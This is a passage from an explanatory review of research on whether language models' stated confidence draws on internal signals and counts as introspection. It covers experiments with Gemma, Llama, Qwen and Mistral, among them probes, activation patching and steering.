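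The 38% is a rough figure. In another analysis in the paper, which used different statistical settings, the line break explained about 75% in total. The 38% also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break had the most effect. A statistical model can find information in activations that the language model never uses, so some of that 38% may not affect the confidence the model states.

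Gemma's average token probability separated its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71, so a separate evaluation is not necessarily a better one.

### Whether the signal helps detect errors

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers to more than 7,000 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma judged 98% of the right answers correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones.

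The researchers then tried to predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject. Token probabilities did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Gemma's earlier stated confidence scored 0.74, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations at the line break, scored 0.96. The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts whether Gemma will reject a wrong answer, not how well it detects errors.

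Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it was asked for a second answer. It always picked the most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the improvement. Among the wrong answers it changed, neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would correct the error. The probe predicted this slightly better than chance, at 0.61.

Patching again supported a causal role for the line break. Hiding the answer nearly eliminated error detection, and restoring the line break's activations brought back about 74% of it. Noising the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer contains much of the same information.

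Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models have a second-order confidence system in Fleming and Daw's sense. Their results count against a simple readout of token probabilities, but an account in which evidence keeps arriving after the decision could also explain them, because a second look at the question gives the model more processing. A better test would be whether answering gives a model information about its own reliability. Models' greater confidence in answers labelled as their own doesn't settle this, because a simple bias towards their own answers would have the same effect.

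### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that accurate reports about internal states are not enough to show introspection in a strong sense. They set two conditions:

- **Privileged access:** as in the last section, the input alone must not be enough to produce the report.
- **Second-order computation:** the model must have a representation that is about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". This is stricter than Fleming and Daw's idea of a separate signal.

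They used the first condition to re-examine experiments in which models learned to label sentences according to a pattern in their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input predicted the labels at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B. In another version, they defined the pattern using scrambled labels, so that it no longer matched the sentences' meaning. Llama then did little better than always choosing the more common label. Its earlier success therefore didn't require access to its activations.

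Singh and colleagues also revisited an experiment by Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic, which added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes did, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and added a condition that left the activations alone but used a prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. They couldn't reliably distinguish the prompt from an injection even when "manipulated text" was offered as a separate option. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting specifically that their activations had been changed.

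Even a model that passed this harder test would not meet the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be highly accurate without representing the activations as the system's own. To tell whether a model follows such a rule or does represent the activations as its own, they think researchers need experiments in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, along with evidence about how the model works inside.

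### How the Gemma findings measure up

Singh and colleagues do not discuss the Gemma experiments, but their conditions can be applied to them.

Privileged access remains untested. The interventions show that Gemma's stated confidence depends on activations at the line break, but everything a model writes depends on its activations. Testing for privileged access requires a comparison with an outside predictor, such as another model that sees the same question and answer and tries to predict Gemma's confidence. Token probabilities can't provide that comparison because they also come from inside Gemma. Different models' confidence has much in common, so an outside predictor might do quite well.

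The evidence that Gemma represents its own states is weaker still. The signal at the line break could mean "1932 fits this question", which is a judgement about the bridge, not about Gemma. One of the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues favours this reading. When they asked Gemma to check wrong answers that it had not written, it could detect those as well, more easily when they were less plausible. The activations at the line break also predicted whether Gemma would go on to give the right answer, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. Since the process also works on answers that Gemma didn't write, it doesn't need to represent anything about Gemma itself.

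Singh and colleagues would count it as supporting evidence if the model used the signal to guide later behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports some evidence that models do this. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, after accounting for the model's answer probabilities. Steering Gemma towards high confidence also made it decline less often. But the researchers derived the steering direction from the probabilities of the answer options, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal behind stated confidence controls whether the model declines.

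It would also help to separate what the signal is supposed to represent from what triggers it. For instance, a researcher could compare answers the model recalled with answers it guessed, where both fit their questions equally well. If the signal represents the model's own processing, it should differ between the two groups.

A weaker notion of introspection requires much less. Some philosophers hold that people learn about their own minds by inference, much as they learn about other people's. Others suggest that we answer "Do I believe the bridge opened in 1932?" just by considering whether it did. A model that checks whether an answer fits a question, then reports the result as its confidence, does something similar. Singh and colleagues accept that this standard is easier to meet and aim their criticism only at the stronger one. The Gemma findings fit the weaker notion well, but this kind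 of introspection gives a model no special authority about itself, since an outsider with the same knowledge could make the same inference.

### Why the stated number can still be wrong

A model's activations can contain information about whether its answer is right even when its stated confidence doesn't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes that reached an AUROC2 of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. It calls this a "readout failure", meaning the signal exists but doesn't reach the output. That explanation may be right, but researchers train such probes on graded answers, so a probe may have learned general rules about which questions are difficult instead of detecting an assessment the model had already made.

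In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on the activations of versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, but they relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations. The cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, stayed below 0.04.

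Two random directions would have about this similarity, since the activations of Qwen2.5 7B have 3,584 dimensions. The two signals could still be related, because probes with very different directions can make similar predictions. When Miao and Ungar instead compared the average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, the similarity in Qwen reached 0.26.

That result came from asking Qwen only how confident it was of getting a question right. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the directions for confidence and accuracy were largely opposite. Miao and Ungar take this as a reason to ask for confidence separately. However, their separate prompt asked for a forecast before Qwen had given an answer, so the result is weak evidence about asking in a follow-up message.

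Their steering results also show how easily a model's stated confidence can be changed. On trivia, Mistral's stated confidence averaged 56%. With a prompt that asked only for confidence, not an answer, steering moved that average to anywhere from 35% to 95%.

#### Components that push confidence up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence numbers. They asked Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, followed by a request for a confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They then traced this change back through the model in cases where the right answer made confidence drop sharply.

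Most of the preference for high numbers came from a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Removing fewer than 1% of the possible connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. Many of the same components mattered across three sets of questions.

These components didn't seem to respond to whether an answer was true. Qwen, for example, said Henry Feilden was an "architect", when he was a politician. The researchers replaced such answers with the right one, a plausible wrong one like "priest", or something unrelated like "board game". All three replacements lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts, on average 8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 respectively. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is true.

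This seems to conflict with the Gemma results, where stated confidence did track correctness to some extent. The choice of cases may explain much of the conflict, because Zhao and colleagues kept only questions where the model rated the right answer below its own wrong one. On such questions, any replacement should lower confidence, even in a model that evaluates answers as well as it can. When they studied cases where the right answer raised confidence, they found a different group of components, with no overlap in the top ten. Another possible explanation is that a model forms a reasonable assessment just after the answer, and later components then push the stated confidence up. Running both kinds of experiment on the same model would help settle this.

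Weakening the components improved calibration, but not always usefully. For Llama on one question set, moderate steering reduced calibration error from 0.570 to 0.063. Slightly stronger steering reduced it to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that the stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. A standard correction fitted to graded answers reduced calibration error to 0.008 without changing the model's internals, so builders have little reason to change them just to fix calibration.

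### Three claims to keep apart

People often treat evidence for one of the following claims as evidence for the others.

| Claim | What supports it | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The report is useful | It predicts errors on graded answers | Varies by model, prompt and task, so builders have to measure it |
| The report draws on an internal signal | Changing the signal changes the report in the expected direction | Good for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly on trivia |
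| The report is metacognition | Depends on the definition | Plausible in the weaker, inferential sense, but not shown in the strong sense |

A confidence report can be useful without any self-knowledge, as with the famous and obscure bridges in the last section. A report that draws on an internal signal can still be useless, because the components that inflate confidence are also internal. A model might also meet the strict conditions for introspection but judge its answers poorly. For instance, it might correctly report that it recalled an answer from memory when that answer is false.

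### What happens when a model answers a reliability prompt

No published study seems to have examined what happens inside a model when it answers a reliability prompt. The error-detection experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest, but it concerned whether an answer was right, which is first-order confidence.

Researchers could use the same techniques to study second-order confidence. Suppose the prompt shows the answer "1932" and a stated confidence of 85%, then asks how reliable the 85% is. The model could base its rating on the displayed number, on the signal that formed after the answer, or on both. Researchers could keep the 85% in the prompt and swap in the activations from just after a different answer, one for which the model's stated confidence varies more when it is asked again. If the reliability rating falls, the model is using more than the displayed number. If the rating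 changes only when the displayed number does, the model may be following a simple rule, such as rating numbers near 100 as reliable.

The two answers would need the same first-order confidence, as in the earlier tests for added information. The model should then still give about 85% after the swap when asked how likely 1932 is to be right.
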